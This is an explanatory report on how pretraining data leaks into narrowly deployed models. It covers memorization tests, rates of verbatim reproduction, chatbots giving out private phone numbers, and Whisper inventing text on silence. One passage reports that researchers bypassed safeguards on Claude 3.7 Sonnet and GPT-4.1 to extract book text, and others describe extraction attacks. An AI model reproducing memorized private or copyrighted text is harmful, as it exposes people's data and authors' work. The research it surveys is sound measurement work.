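# How pretraining data leaks into the outputs of models deployed for one task

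## What does it mean for pretraining content to leak into a narrow task?

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes outputs "thanks for watching" when its input is silence or background noise. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, attribute this largely to the video transcriptions in its training data.

Developers often take a model trained on a broad sweep of the web and give it a single job, such as transcribing speech, translating, completing code or talking to children through a toy. Pretraining content leaks when the model's output includes material that it learned in that broad training and that the job does not call for. For example, a phrase that makes sense at the end of an online video can appear in the transcript of a medical appointment. Some leaks are merely odd, but others put obscenities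 into a transcript or a private person's phone number into a chat.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*). Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Mary had a little", for example, a model will assign a high probability to "lamb", but if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might predict "wombat" instead (Carlini, 2020, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*).

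A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. It can always take the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which they call sampling. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

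The product of the token probabilities shrinks fast unless nearly every token is close to certain. A 100-token passage with a probability of 0.99 per token has about a 37% chance of being generated exactly. At 0.5 per token, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰. So a model that recites a long, unusual passage exactly is very unlikely to have done so by chance.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training program runs through an enormous body of data, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimizes the negative logarithm of the product above. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the ideal solution would be to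 memorize what follows every prefix in the training set. Real models mostly generalize, but training reinforces anything that helps prediction, including spelling, facts, tones of voice and occasionally a whole page of text. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful output.

### What narrowing changes

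Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or a way of behaving, and it changes the weights. An instruction in the prompt, such as a request to translate the next sentence into French, leaves the weights unchanged but adds tokens before the user's text, which shifts the probabilities of what follows. Developers can also narrow a model from outside by fixing its output format or by building a product that offers only one function.

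In the last step of its computation, the model gives each candidate token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. No finite score gives a probability of exactly zero. A token that scores 14 points below the top token still has a little under a millionth of the top token's probability. The request for French raises the scores of French words and lowers most others, which makes the unwanted continuation less likely. It doesn't change the model's weights, so they would still produce that continuation after the right preceding tokens.

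Fine-tuning is less clear-cut because it does change the weights, though only in response to the new examples. Training on ten thousand pairs of English and French sentences pushes the model towards translation, but none of those pairs penalizes it for completing an old news article from memory. The model may still lose some old material, because all tasks share the same weights. There is no general reason to expect all of it to disappear, and how much remains has to be measured experimentally.

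Safeguards around the model also do not change what it contains. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright, argue that memorization happens during training and that a copied passage in the output is a symptom of it. A company can filter out such passages before they reach users, but they remain in the model. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, similarly observes that the usual fixes for Whisper, such as speech detectors and lists of banned phrases, help without changing any of the weights.

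Pretraining content often becomes a likely output again when the task's input gives the model little guidance. Whisper pairs a component that processes audio with a decoder that is in effect a language model. Normally the audio determines which words come next. When the audio contains no speech, Zolkepli explains, the decoder relies on its learned expectations about text and writes something fluent.

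### Three kinds of leaked material

Memorized text is a training passage that a model can reproduce word for word or almost word for word. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the start of the third chapter of the first Harry Potter novel, and the model continued it correctly for about 240 words. They also imagined a translation system outputting the same page for no reason, which would be a clear case of leakage. Because the passage is a fixed string, a developer who knows of it can search for it, either to remove it from the training data or to catch it in the model's output.

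The obscene threat that Barański and colleagues got from Whisper, on audio in which nobody spoke, looks more like a learned tendency. A learned tendency is a tone, attitude or habit that a model picks up from its data and that isn't tied to any one passage. The label is provisional, because the threat would count as memorized text if somebody found that exact sentence in a caption file. A list of banned sentences does little against abuse that can be worded differently each time, so a remedy has to judge what the output means or weaken the habit in training.

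Pretraining content can also leak as out-of-scope knowledge, which is accurate general knowledge that the product was not meant to offer. For example, a child might ask a talking toy about sex and get a frank, correct answer fit for an adult. That answer contains no copied passages, insults or mistakes. Removing the knowledge from the model is a poor option. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that models need to retain facts and common idioms to answer questions and write fluently. Other products built on the same model may depend on the same facts, and the toy may need them to recognize questions it should turn away. It is more sensible to limit what the toy says to suit its purpose and audience.

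A single output can contain more than one kind of leakage, and a fix for one kind may not work on another. For example, a filter that removes every copied passage would not change the toy's answer.

### Ordinary use and deliberate extraction

Much of the evidence about memorized text comes from people who deliberately looked for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "extraction" only for cases where a user intentionally gets a model to produce a copy of training data. Their broader term, "regurgitation", covers any such copy, whatever the user intended. Aerni and colleagues coined "non-adversarial reproduction" for cases where a model repeats training text in response to natural, harmless requests, which are the cases that matter most to an ordinary product.

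The distinction became a legal dispute in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT could output long stretches of its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used the system in atypical ways. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who mocked the suit by saying that a toothpick also contains today's Times if one measures it in exactly the right way and decodes the number. On that view, the copying results from the prompt.

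Cowen's joke is fair for some prompts. Carlini and colleagues concede that a model told to repeat a sentence will repeat it, which proves nothing about its training, so they prompt only with short prefixes. But when a short prompt brings back hundreds of words of one particular article, the words must come from the model, because the prompt didn't contain them. Cooper and Grimmelmann are right that a user with no bad intentions could then receive them too. In one small example, Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training passage among 1,000 samples of GPT-3's output that OpenAI had published.

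A successful extraction shows what a model can produce when someone deliberately tries to extract pretraining content, but it is weak evidence of how often customers will see such content. Estimating that requires measuring how often it appears in ordinary use.

### Why a very rare leak still reaches users

If a service produces ten million outputs a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being unwanted, it will produce ten unwanted outputs a day on average. If the outputs are independent, the chance of a day with none is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000, which means roughly one such day every sixty years.

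Testing before release would almost certainly miss a leak that occurs once in a million outputs. A trial of 1,000 outputs has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one instance, and a 95% chance would require about three million outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes this as a general problem, since evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day.

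A single average rate also hides which kinds of request cause leaks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of an unusual type, and the model leaks on one in a hundred of those. The overall rate is again one in a million, but anyone who tested only the unusual type would find the leak within a few hundred tries. For example, Zolkepli found that one version of Whisper wrote words on 61.9% of silent clips, a failure that a test on clear speech would never show.

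Jones and colleagues build on this unevenness. For each query they estimate an elicitation probability, the share of repeated answers that show the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and the few largest values often contribute most of it. The researchers found that the largest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest in a small test, after transforming them with logarithms, and extend it to the size of the deployment. Forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse.

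That is useful, though being off by a factor of ten could mean ten leaks a day instead of one. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones. The behaviours studied were things like giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, and leaks may not follow the same curve.

### Information out of its proper context

Researchers have worried about leaks into customer-facing products for almost as long as they have studied extraction. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, could reproduce a real person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. They warned that a dialogue system might answer one user's query with another user's phone number. In 2021 Wallace and colleagues, from the same team, warned that a customer service chatbot might give out the contact details of the same person, a man they call Peter W.

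Peter W.'s details were already public on six professional web pages, but Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can still violate his privacy by repeating them. They rely on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information is shared in ways people expect, given the context it came from. Peter W. published his details as contact information for a software project, so a shop's chatbot that gives them to an annoyed customer breaks those expectations. Wallace and colleagues add that a search engine collects the same details but displays them in a well-defined place, as search results.

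Brown and colleagues write that publicly available text is not always text its author intended for the public. People post other people's details to harass them, and they write on social media for an audience of acquaintances. To respect privacy, a model would have to reveal information only in the right settings and to the right people, and the text seldom specifies either. Pretraining makes this worse because the model learns a phone number but loses most of the context that would show whom it was meant for.

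Something close to the harm that the GPT-2 researchers described has now happened, though with general chatbots rather than narrow deployments. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a newspaper report, describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from strangers trying to reach a pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a restaurant and other businesses. One sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini gave his number as the pharmacy's. In another case, the number came from ChatGPT. Gizmodo (2026) reports a similar story from Israel, where a software developer began to get customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number, and mentions the common assumption that such numbers come from training data.

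It is harder to say whether Fernando's case involves pretraining at all. The models may have memorized his number, or they may have generated a plausible string of digits that happened to be his, which would be a factual error. Or the chatbots may have searched the web while answering and copied the number from a page. In that case, the fault lies with the page or with how the chatbot read it, and retraining the model would not help.

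Fernando came to doubt that the machine was making the number up, because the calls kept coming. Random nine-digit numbers would hardly ever match the same person's number eight times, but a model's inventions aren't random in that way, and a number with a convenient pattern could recur. A model can also mix memory and error in one sentence. Wallace and colleagues saw GPT-2 write a news story about a real murder and name as the killer someone who was the victim of a different murder. To separate the explanations for Fernando's calls, an investigator would need the record of what each chatbot had fetched and a search of the training data for his number, and outsiders rarely get either.

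## How much training text do models store, and how often do they repeat it?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a chatbot remembered a phone number or made it up. Researchers who study memorization avoid this problem by starting with a passage they know is in the training data and testing whether the model can reproduce it.

### The 50-token test

The usual test for memorization splits a 100-token passage from the training data in two. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens (roughly 38 words), lets it write the next 50 by greedy decoding, and counts the passage as memorized if the result matches the original exactly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, call this the most common procedure in research and in the reports that companies publish with their models. Repeating the test on a random sample of passages gives an estimate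 of how much of the training data the model can reproduce.

Early work did not estimate how much training text models store. When Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-2 in 2020, they picked out 1,800 pieces of its output that looked memorized, and OpenAI helped them confirm that over 600 were exact copies of training text. The copies included contact details, chat logs and computer code, and some appeared in only one training document. The study disproved many researchers' expectation that large models would memorize very little because they predict new text almost as well as their training text. However, the count includes only the passages the team happened to find.

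In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) came much closer to measuring the total amount memorized. They studied the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of web pages, books and code. By prompting the models with passages from their training data, they found that the largest, with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of the collection. They calculated that the earlier GPT-2 study had established a minimum of only 0.00000015% of GPT-2's training data.

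"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" also found that memorization grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data and the length of the prompt. It measured these trends on a sample with far more duplicated text than The Pile as a whole, so its percentages don't describe the whole collection. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by about 19 percentage points. Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, but they did complete some, so removing duplicates from the data reduces memorization without ending it. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so some memorized text appears only when the prompt already contains a long stretch of it.

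### Telling memory from prediction

A model can also produce the right words without having seen the passage. Almost any model will finish "to whom it may" with "concern". Carlini and colleagues therefore also tested their Pile passages on GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

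Prediction is easiest to mistake for memory when the model has to supply only a few tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right, but also about 1.84% of the new ones, which it can't have memorized. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was prediction. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it got 0.74% of the training passages right and just one of the new ones, which turned out to repeat text from the training data.

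The researchers turn this comparison into a formal test. For every passage, they calculate the probability that the model will produce the ending, given the beginning. They rank the N new passages by that probability and choose a false-positive rate α, which is the share of unseen passages they are prepared to mistake for memorized ones. A training passage then counts as memorized only if its probability is higher than that of the new passage at rank K, where

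K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 5,000 new passages and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 5, so a training passage has to beat the fifth-highest score. This works because an unseen passage chosen in the same way would be equally likely to land at any of the N + 1 ranks. It would beat the passage at rank K with a probability of at most K/(N + 1), which is no more than α. At about that rate, and after subtracting the expected false positives, 2.64% of the 50-token endings counted as memorized, against 1.06% of the 10-token endings.

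The guarantee holds only if the new passages resemble the old ones in source, length and style. Without a fair comparison, a test can count text as memorized even if the model never trained on it. One earlier method treated a sentence as memorized if some prompt shorter than the sentence could elicit it. Such a prompt was found for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also found one for that line using Meta's Llama 2, then found another for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that.

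Length matters mainly because long passages are hard to guess. A nine-digit phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, yet a model that had never seen it would seldom get it right. A test on phone numbers would need its own comparison set of real numbers that the model can't have seen.

### How likely a stored passage is to come out

Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no for each passage. Many products draw their tokens at random, however, so their users face a probability. Let q be the probability that one sample reproduces the passage after a given prompt. A researcher can calculate q by multiplying the token probabilities, without generating any text. If a system answers the same prompt n times, the chance that the passage appears at least once is

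1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.001, the chance reaches 50% when 0.999ⁿ = 0.5. That gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 samples. It reaches 95% at about 2,995.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability of 0.001 as its threshold for successful extraction. Over 50 tokens, this requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token, which is very high for prose. In one of the paper's examples, the first version of Llama reproduces a passage from *The Great Gatsby* verbatim about one time in seven. The 50-token test misses this passage because the greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. If continuations with up to five token edits also count, the probability rises to at least 0.72.

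The choice of measure can change the estimate about fourfold. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2's largest version, the team found these shares:

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The figures in the bottom row are minimums, because the search can miss some continuations. On Wikipedia passages newer than the model, the rates stayed close to zero.

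A model also stores much text that it will almost never output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors. They first removed text the model had seen from the later books, such as the lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" quoted in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then looked for passages in each older book to which the model assigned a higher probability than to anything in the newer one. Such passages covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*.

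Many of those probabilities were tiny. The cutoff for *The Da Vinci Code* was about 10⁻²¹, and a passage with that probability needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted with 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% if near copies count. Both figures assume that the prompt contains the 50 tokens that precede the passage in the book. For a developer worried about output, the 12.3% is more relevant than the 68.5%, which may matter in a copyright case about what the model contains.

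### Books from commercial models

Commercial chat models are harder to test, because their makers train them to refuse some requests and often filter their output. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless recovered long stretches of books from four of them in August and September 2025. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures include only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. The team had to bypass safeguards to get the text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok.

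That novel was an extreme case. Most of the team's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 was known to have memorized. The team also used different settings for each of the four models, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of them could continue even its opening. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the text recovered from the other books.

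Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words. Products built on these models use the same weights, though researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning changes what a model can recall of a book. Like any extraction result, the Grok 3 figure is weak evidence of what customers would receive by accident.

### Why accurate models memorize

Models seem to need some memorization to be accurate. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman made the best-known argument for this in 2020. He starts from the long tail of most natural data, in which a few kinds of example are very common and a vast number are rare. If a kind makes up one in a million documents, a training set of a million documents will contain about one example of it. One such kind has little effect on overall accuracy, but 200,000 of them would make up a fifth of all documents. A model that learned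 nothing from single examples would do badly on that fifth.

During training, there is often no way to tell whether an odd example is an error or represents a rare kind. Feldman argues that memorizing it is usually better, because a memorized error will seldom affect anything else, while a memorized example of a rare kind will help with the next case of that kind.

Some practical evidence supports this. Differentially private training, a family of methods that limits the influence of any single example on the model, often reduces accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues attribute this to a failure to capture the long tail. But Feldman's argument is about classification, such as naming the bird in an unusual photograph. That is very different from reciting a news article, and Aerni and colleagues suggest that models may not need to memorize long passages to perform well. Feldman's argument gives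 developers a reason to let a model remember some individual examples, but it doesn't show that the model needs to store a stranger's phone number.

### What ordinary requests bring back

Aerni and colleagues measured how much existing text models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including short stories, tutorials, film reviews and recommendation letters, to 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They calculated what share of the characters in the answers belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also occur in the web text, discounting wording that came from the prompt.

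The average share ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in 72,839 answers from two public collections of real conversations, so the researchers' choice of prompts doesn't explain the result.

The 15% of model output that matched text in the index includes some that isn't plagiarized. Fifty characters are only about nine words, and some of the matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were more distinctive, such as part of a sentence about the frequency of microwaves, which occurs on only a handful of web pages. The count also misses some copying, since the models may have learned from newer or private text that the index doesn't contain.

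As a baseline, the researchers collected stories and explanations that people had posted online in response to the same prompts, after the models' training cutoffs. The median human text had no 50-character match, whereas the median share of matching text was as high as 7.5% for some models. Human film reviews were an exception. Their median was also zero, but their average was over 7% because some reviewers had copied. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, 101 contained text from older reviews on the same site and 21 came from other websites.

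A comparison of news articles gives more direct evidence of memorization. The researchers asked models for articles about 20 real events from before their training cutoffs and 20 from after. The share of matching text was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Articles about the later events could still match older journalism, through standard news phrasing and text the models remembered from other stories. The comparison roughly suggests that about half of the overlap for the earlier events comes from having seen coverage of those events. With only 20 prompts in each group, the exact ratio is uncertain.

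Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, contained one of at least 1,000. At that rate, a service that produced ten million answers a day to a similar mix of requests would send out about a thousand answers with a match of at least 1,000 characters daily. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server, and Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. The longest matches from six of nine models examined contained code, although none of the prompts was explicitly a programming task.

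Requests for explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as requests for creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the short stories written for one online forum's prompts contained no match.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for the chat models of 2026. The closest recent work is by Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, who studied three base models with fully public training data. They could therefore check every output against everything the model had learned from in pretraining, instead of relying on a sample of the web. They generated 10,000 outputs for each type of prompt and counted those that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data:

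| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The models rarely copied long passages of training text when prompted with an everyday sentence, but they often did when given an empty prompt. With an empty prompt, OLMo 3 copied most often, mostly reproducing coding exercises and other code. The model that copied least often wrote mostly in Danish, and the researchers compared its output with English training data. Most of the long matches after empty prompts were text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and page templates, although two of the models also repeated passages that occur only once.

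When Barmina and colleagues supplied the first 50 tokens of a document, the models wrote its true continuation in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a test that looks only for the true continuation would have missed them. The researchers warn against applying their rates to models trained further as assistants, since that training could raise or lower the rates.

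Evidence on current commercial models is fragmentary. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied research papers written by AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol. The models received the titles and abstracts of real papers, some of them from 2019 and so probably in the training data. A check for shared sequences of 8 and 13 words found no sign that the GPT models had reproduced the originals. However, the check covered only one kind of writing and compared each output only with the corresponding original paper.

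In the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). That is one in about 830,000, or 0.00012%. The parties dispute this rate (Rijo, *Explaining regurgitation*, 2026). The publishers have asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million chats it handed over that the sample was unusable, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). Even if the count is right, its meaning depends on how the expert defined a verbatim output and which texts the search covered.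 It can't be compared directly with a count of 50-character matches against the whole web.

### What the figures imply for a narrow deployment

Many narrow deployments produce outputs too short for the worst cases of copying. An 80-character caption, for example, can't contain a 1,000-character copy of a Wikipedia article. But memorization tests also miss short leaks. "Thanks for watching" has 19 characters, too few for either the 50-character count or the 50-token test, and a model could produce it without having memorized any particular video. A low memorization score is therefore weak evidence that a transcription system is free of leaks. The same tests detect abusive language and unsuitable knowledge only when the model expresses them in copied words.

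Averages over many kinds of writing are also a poor guide to how much training text a single-task product will repeat. A support tool that explains how to configure software resembles the tutorials in which Aerni and colleagues found some of their longest copies. A storytelling app is closer to the short stories, where many answers had no match. Each product would need to be measured on its own requests.

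Leaks are more regular when requests are uniform. Suppose an app sends the model the same blank form 10,000 times a day, and each time the model has a 0.001 probability of responding with a particular memorized passage. The passage will appear about ten times a day, probably for the first time within the first 700 requests. The leak is also easier to find in advance, because a developer who runs that one input 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing it. Trying 3,000 different inputs once each would probably miss it.

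The high rates that Barmina and colleagues found for empty prompts resemble Whisper's behaviour on silence, because in both cases the model has little except its training to draw on. The comparison is loose, since their models process only text and aren't trained for a specific task, but it is still a good reason to test how a product handles an empty field, a silent recording or a single word.

Instructions reduce average overlap more than they reduce rare, long copies. When Aerni and colleagues told models to write only original text, the average overlap for Llama 3.1 fell from about 16% to about 6%, but models given that instruction still occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters. A standard assistant prompt, which is closer to what most products use, made no difference to matches longer than about 100 characters.

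Code completion is the narrow task most like the extraction tests, because the model has to continue a long piece of existing text. If a programmer opens a file that begins like a widely copied one, the prompt may be almost identical to a training passage. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, rarely repeated memorized code in ordinary use, and did so mostly when the prompt contained long excerpts very similar to its training data. They suggest that developers could reduce the risk by limiting prompt length. Shorter prompts would make a coding assistant's suggestions less useful, however, because the model needs the surrounding code.

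## Why do transcription systems write sentences that nobody said?

In a transcription system, most of the prompt is sound. Whisper works through a recording in 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A neural network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that describe the audio. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, describe how the decoder then writes the transcript. At each step it computes

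Pr(next token | audio, tokens so far)

The preceding tokens help the decoder when the sound is ambiguous. "Pears" and "pairs" sound the same, but "pears" is far more likely after "she peeled two". The decoder can also use the transcript of the previous segment, so a mistake in one segment may carry over into the next.

### When the audio contains no speech

Bayes' theorem shows how much the audio ought to matter. The probability of a transcript y, given the audio a, is

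Pr(y | a) = Pr(a | y) × Pr(y) / Pr(a)

Here Pr(y) is the probability of the transcript before anyone hears the recording, and Pr(a | y) measures how well the sound fits the transcript. When somebody speaks clearly, the sound fits one sentence far better than the rest, so Pr(y) hardly matters. The hum of a fridge fits every sentence about equally badly, so the ranking depends almost entirely on Pr(y), which favours whatever was common in the training transcripts. Whisper doesn't calculate these terms separately, but its training pushes it towards the same answers.

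An empty transcript is the best match for the hum, so a model that had learned from accurate transcripts should write nothing. OpenAI tried to teach Whisper this by training it to output a special no-speech marker for segments without speech, although it included only a sample of those segments. When Whisper is in use, the decoder writes a transcript anyway, and the surrounding software then keeps or discards it. Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability was not reliable enough on its own. Their rule discards the text only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37.

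Stock phrases easily get past such a rule because a word like "watching" is likely to follow "thanks for" whatever the audio contains. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the model often assigns high probabilities to its invented text and an unexpectedly low probability to the no-speech marker. The result is a detached hallucination, which is fluent output with no basis in the input. Translation systems also produce these.

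### Pauses in real speech

Invented text also appears in transcripts of people talking. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's transcription service on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through the service twice, in April and May 2023. Because invented text usually changed from one run to the next, they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those segments by hand.

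The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of those tested. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that appeared identically in both transcriptions of a segment. The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate, with the invented text added at the end. When one speaker retold *Cinderella*, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" When another described a rescue by the fire department, it added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

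Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful. Of all the invented passages, 19% contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% contained false names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated video presenters, thanked viewers or gave web addresses. Some passages fell into more than one group.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, pauses account for much of this gap but not all of it. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, against 15% in the control group, and a difference of that size raises the modeled odds of invented text by about 28%. Within each group, pauses predicted little. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text were 42.4% non-vocal on average, compared with 40.6%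 for other segments.

When the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. In the spring, about 83% of the transcripts of those segments had contained inventions, so an unchanged system would have failed on roughly 150 of them, and chance can't explain the difference. The researchers credit an update that OpenAI made in late November. They also ran the segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable inventions. However, they had selected the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison is biased against Whisper.

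By then hospitals were using the technology. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which estimated that the tool had been used for about seven million medical visits. (Schellmann was also one of the researchers on *Careless Whisper*.) OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, and one of the made-up phrases in the AphasiaBank tests named a drug that doesn't exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Nabla had fine-tuned its version on medical language and required clinicians to review the notes, so the 1.4% rate may not apply to it. But the tool erased the original audio, so nobody could go back and check a doubtful sentence against it.

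### Recordings with no speech at all

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech, including noises, silence, animals and machines. They left out any clip whose labels mentioned voices or music. The model wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of the clips, or 40.3%.

"Thank you" made up 24.8% of this text and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. The ten most common outputs made up over half. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit from a volunteer captioning project, appeared in about 560 transcripts. Some lines were obscene, including the threat described earlier, but the researchers don't say how often these occurred.

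Some of the output did depend on the sound. "Meow" was among the 15 most common results, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) report in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that a clip of a barking dog became "dog, dog, dog, dog". Length also mattered. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to set durations, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The same noise often produced different text at different lengths, so the character of the sound can't determine the phrase.

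### Strong expectations or mislabelled silence?

In notes reproduced on DeepInfra's *whisper tiny* page, OpenAI suggested that Whisper invents text because of its general knowledge of language. This is the account given above, in which the decoder's expectations determine the output when the audio is uninformative. Aparin and colleagues give another explanation. Nobody checked the training data by hand, so silent or musical segments may have come with text, and the model may have learned to associate silence or music with that text.

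This is plausible because OpenAI built its dataset by pairing each 30-second audio segment with whatever part of the transcript fell within it. A subtitle credit shown over closing music would therefore have become the correct transcript for a segment of music. Radford and colleagues also found many poorly aligned transcripts when they inspected their data, and removed the worst sources they could identify. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) offers the related hypothesis that Whisper saw too few silent segments with empty transcripts.

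Both explanations trace the invented sentences to pretraining, but they imply different fixes. If the model writes sign-offs because it learned to associate silence with credits, removing the credits from silent training segments should stop them. If the cause is the model's general expectations, it would write some other fluent phrase instead after that change.

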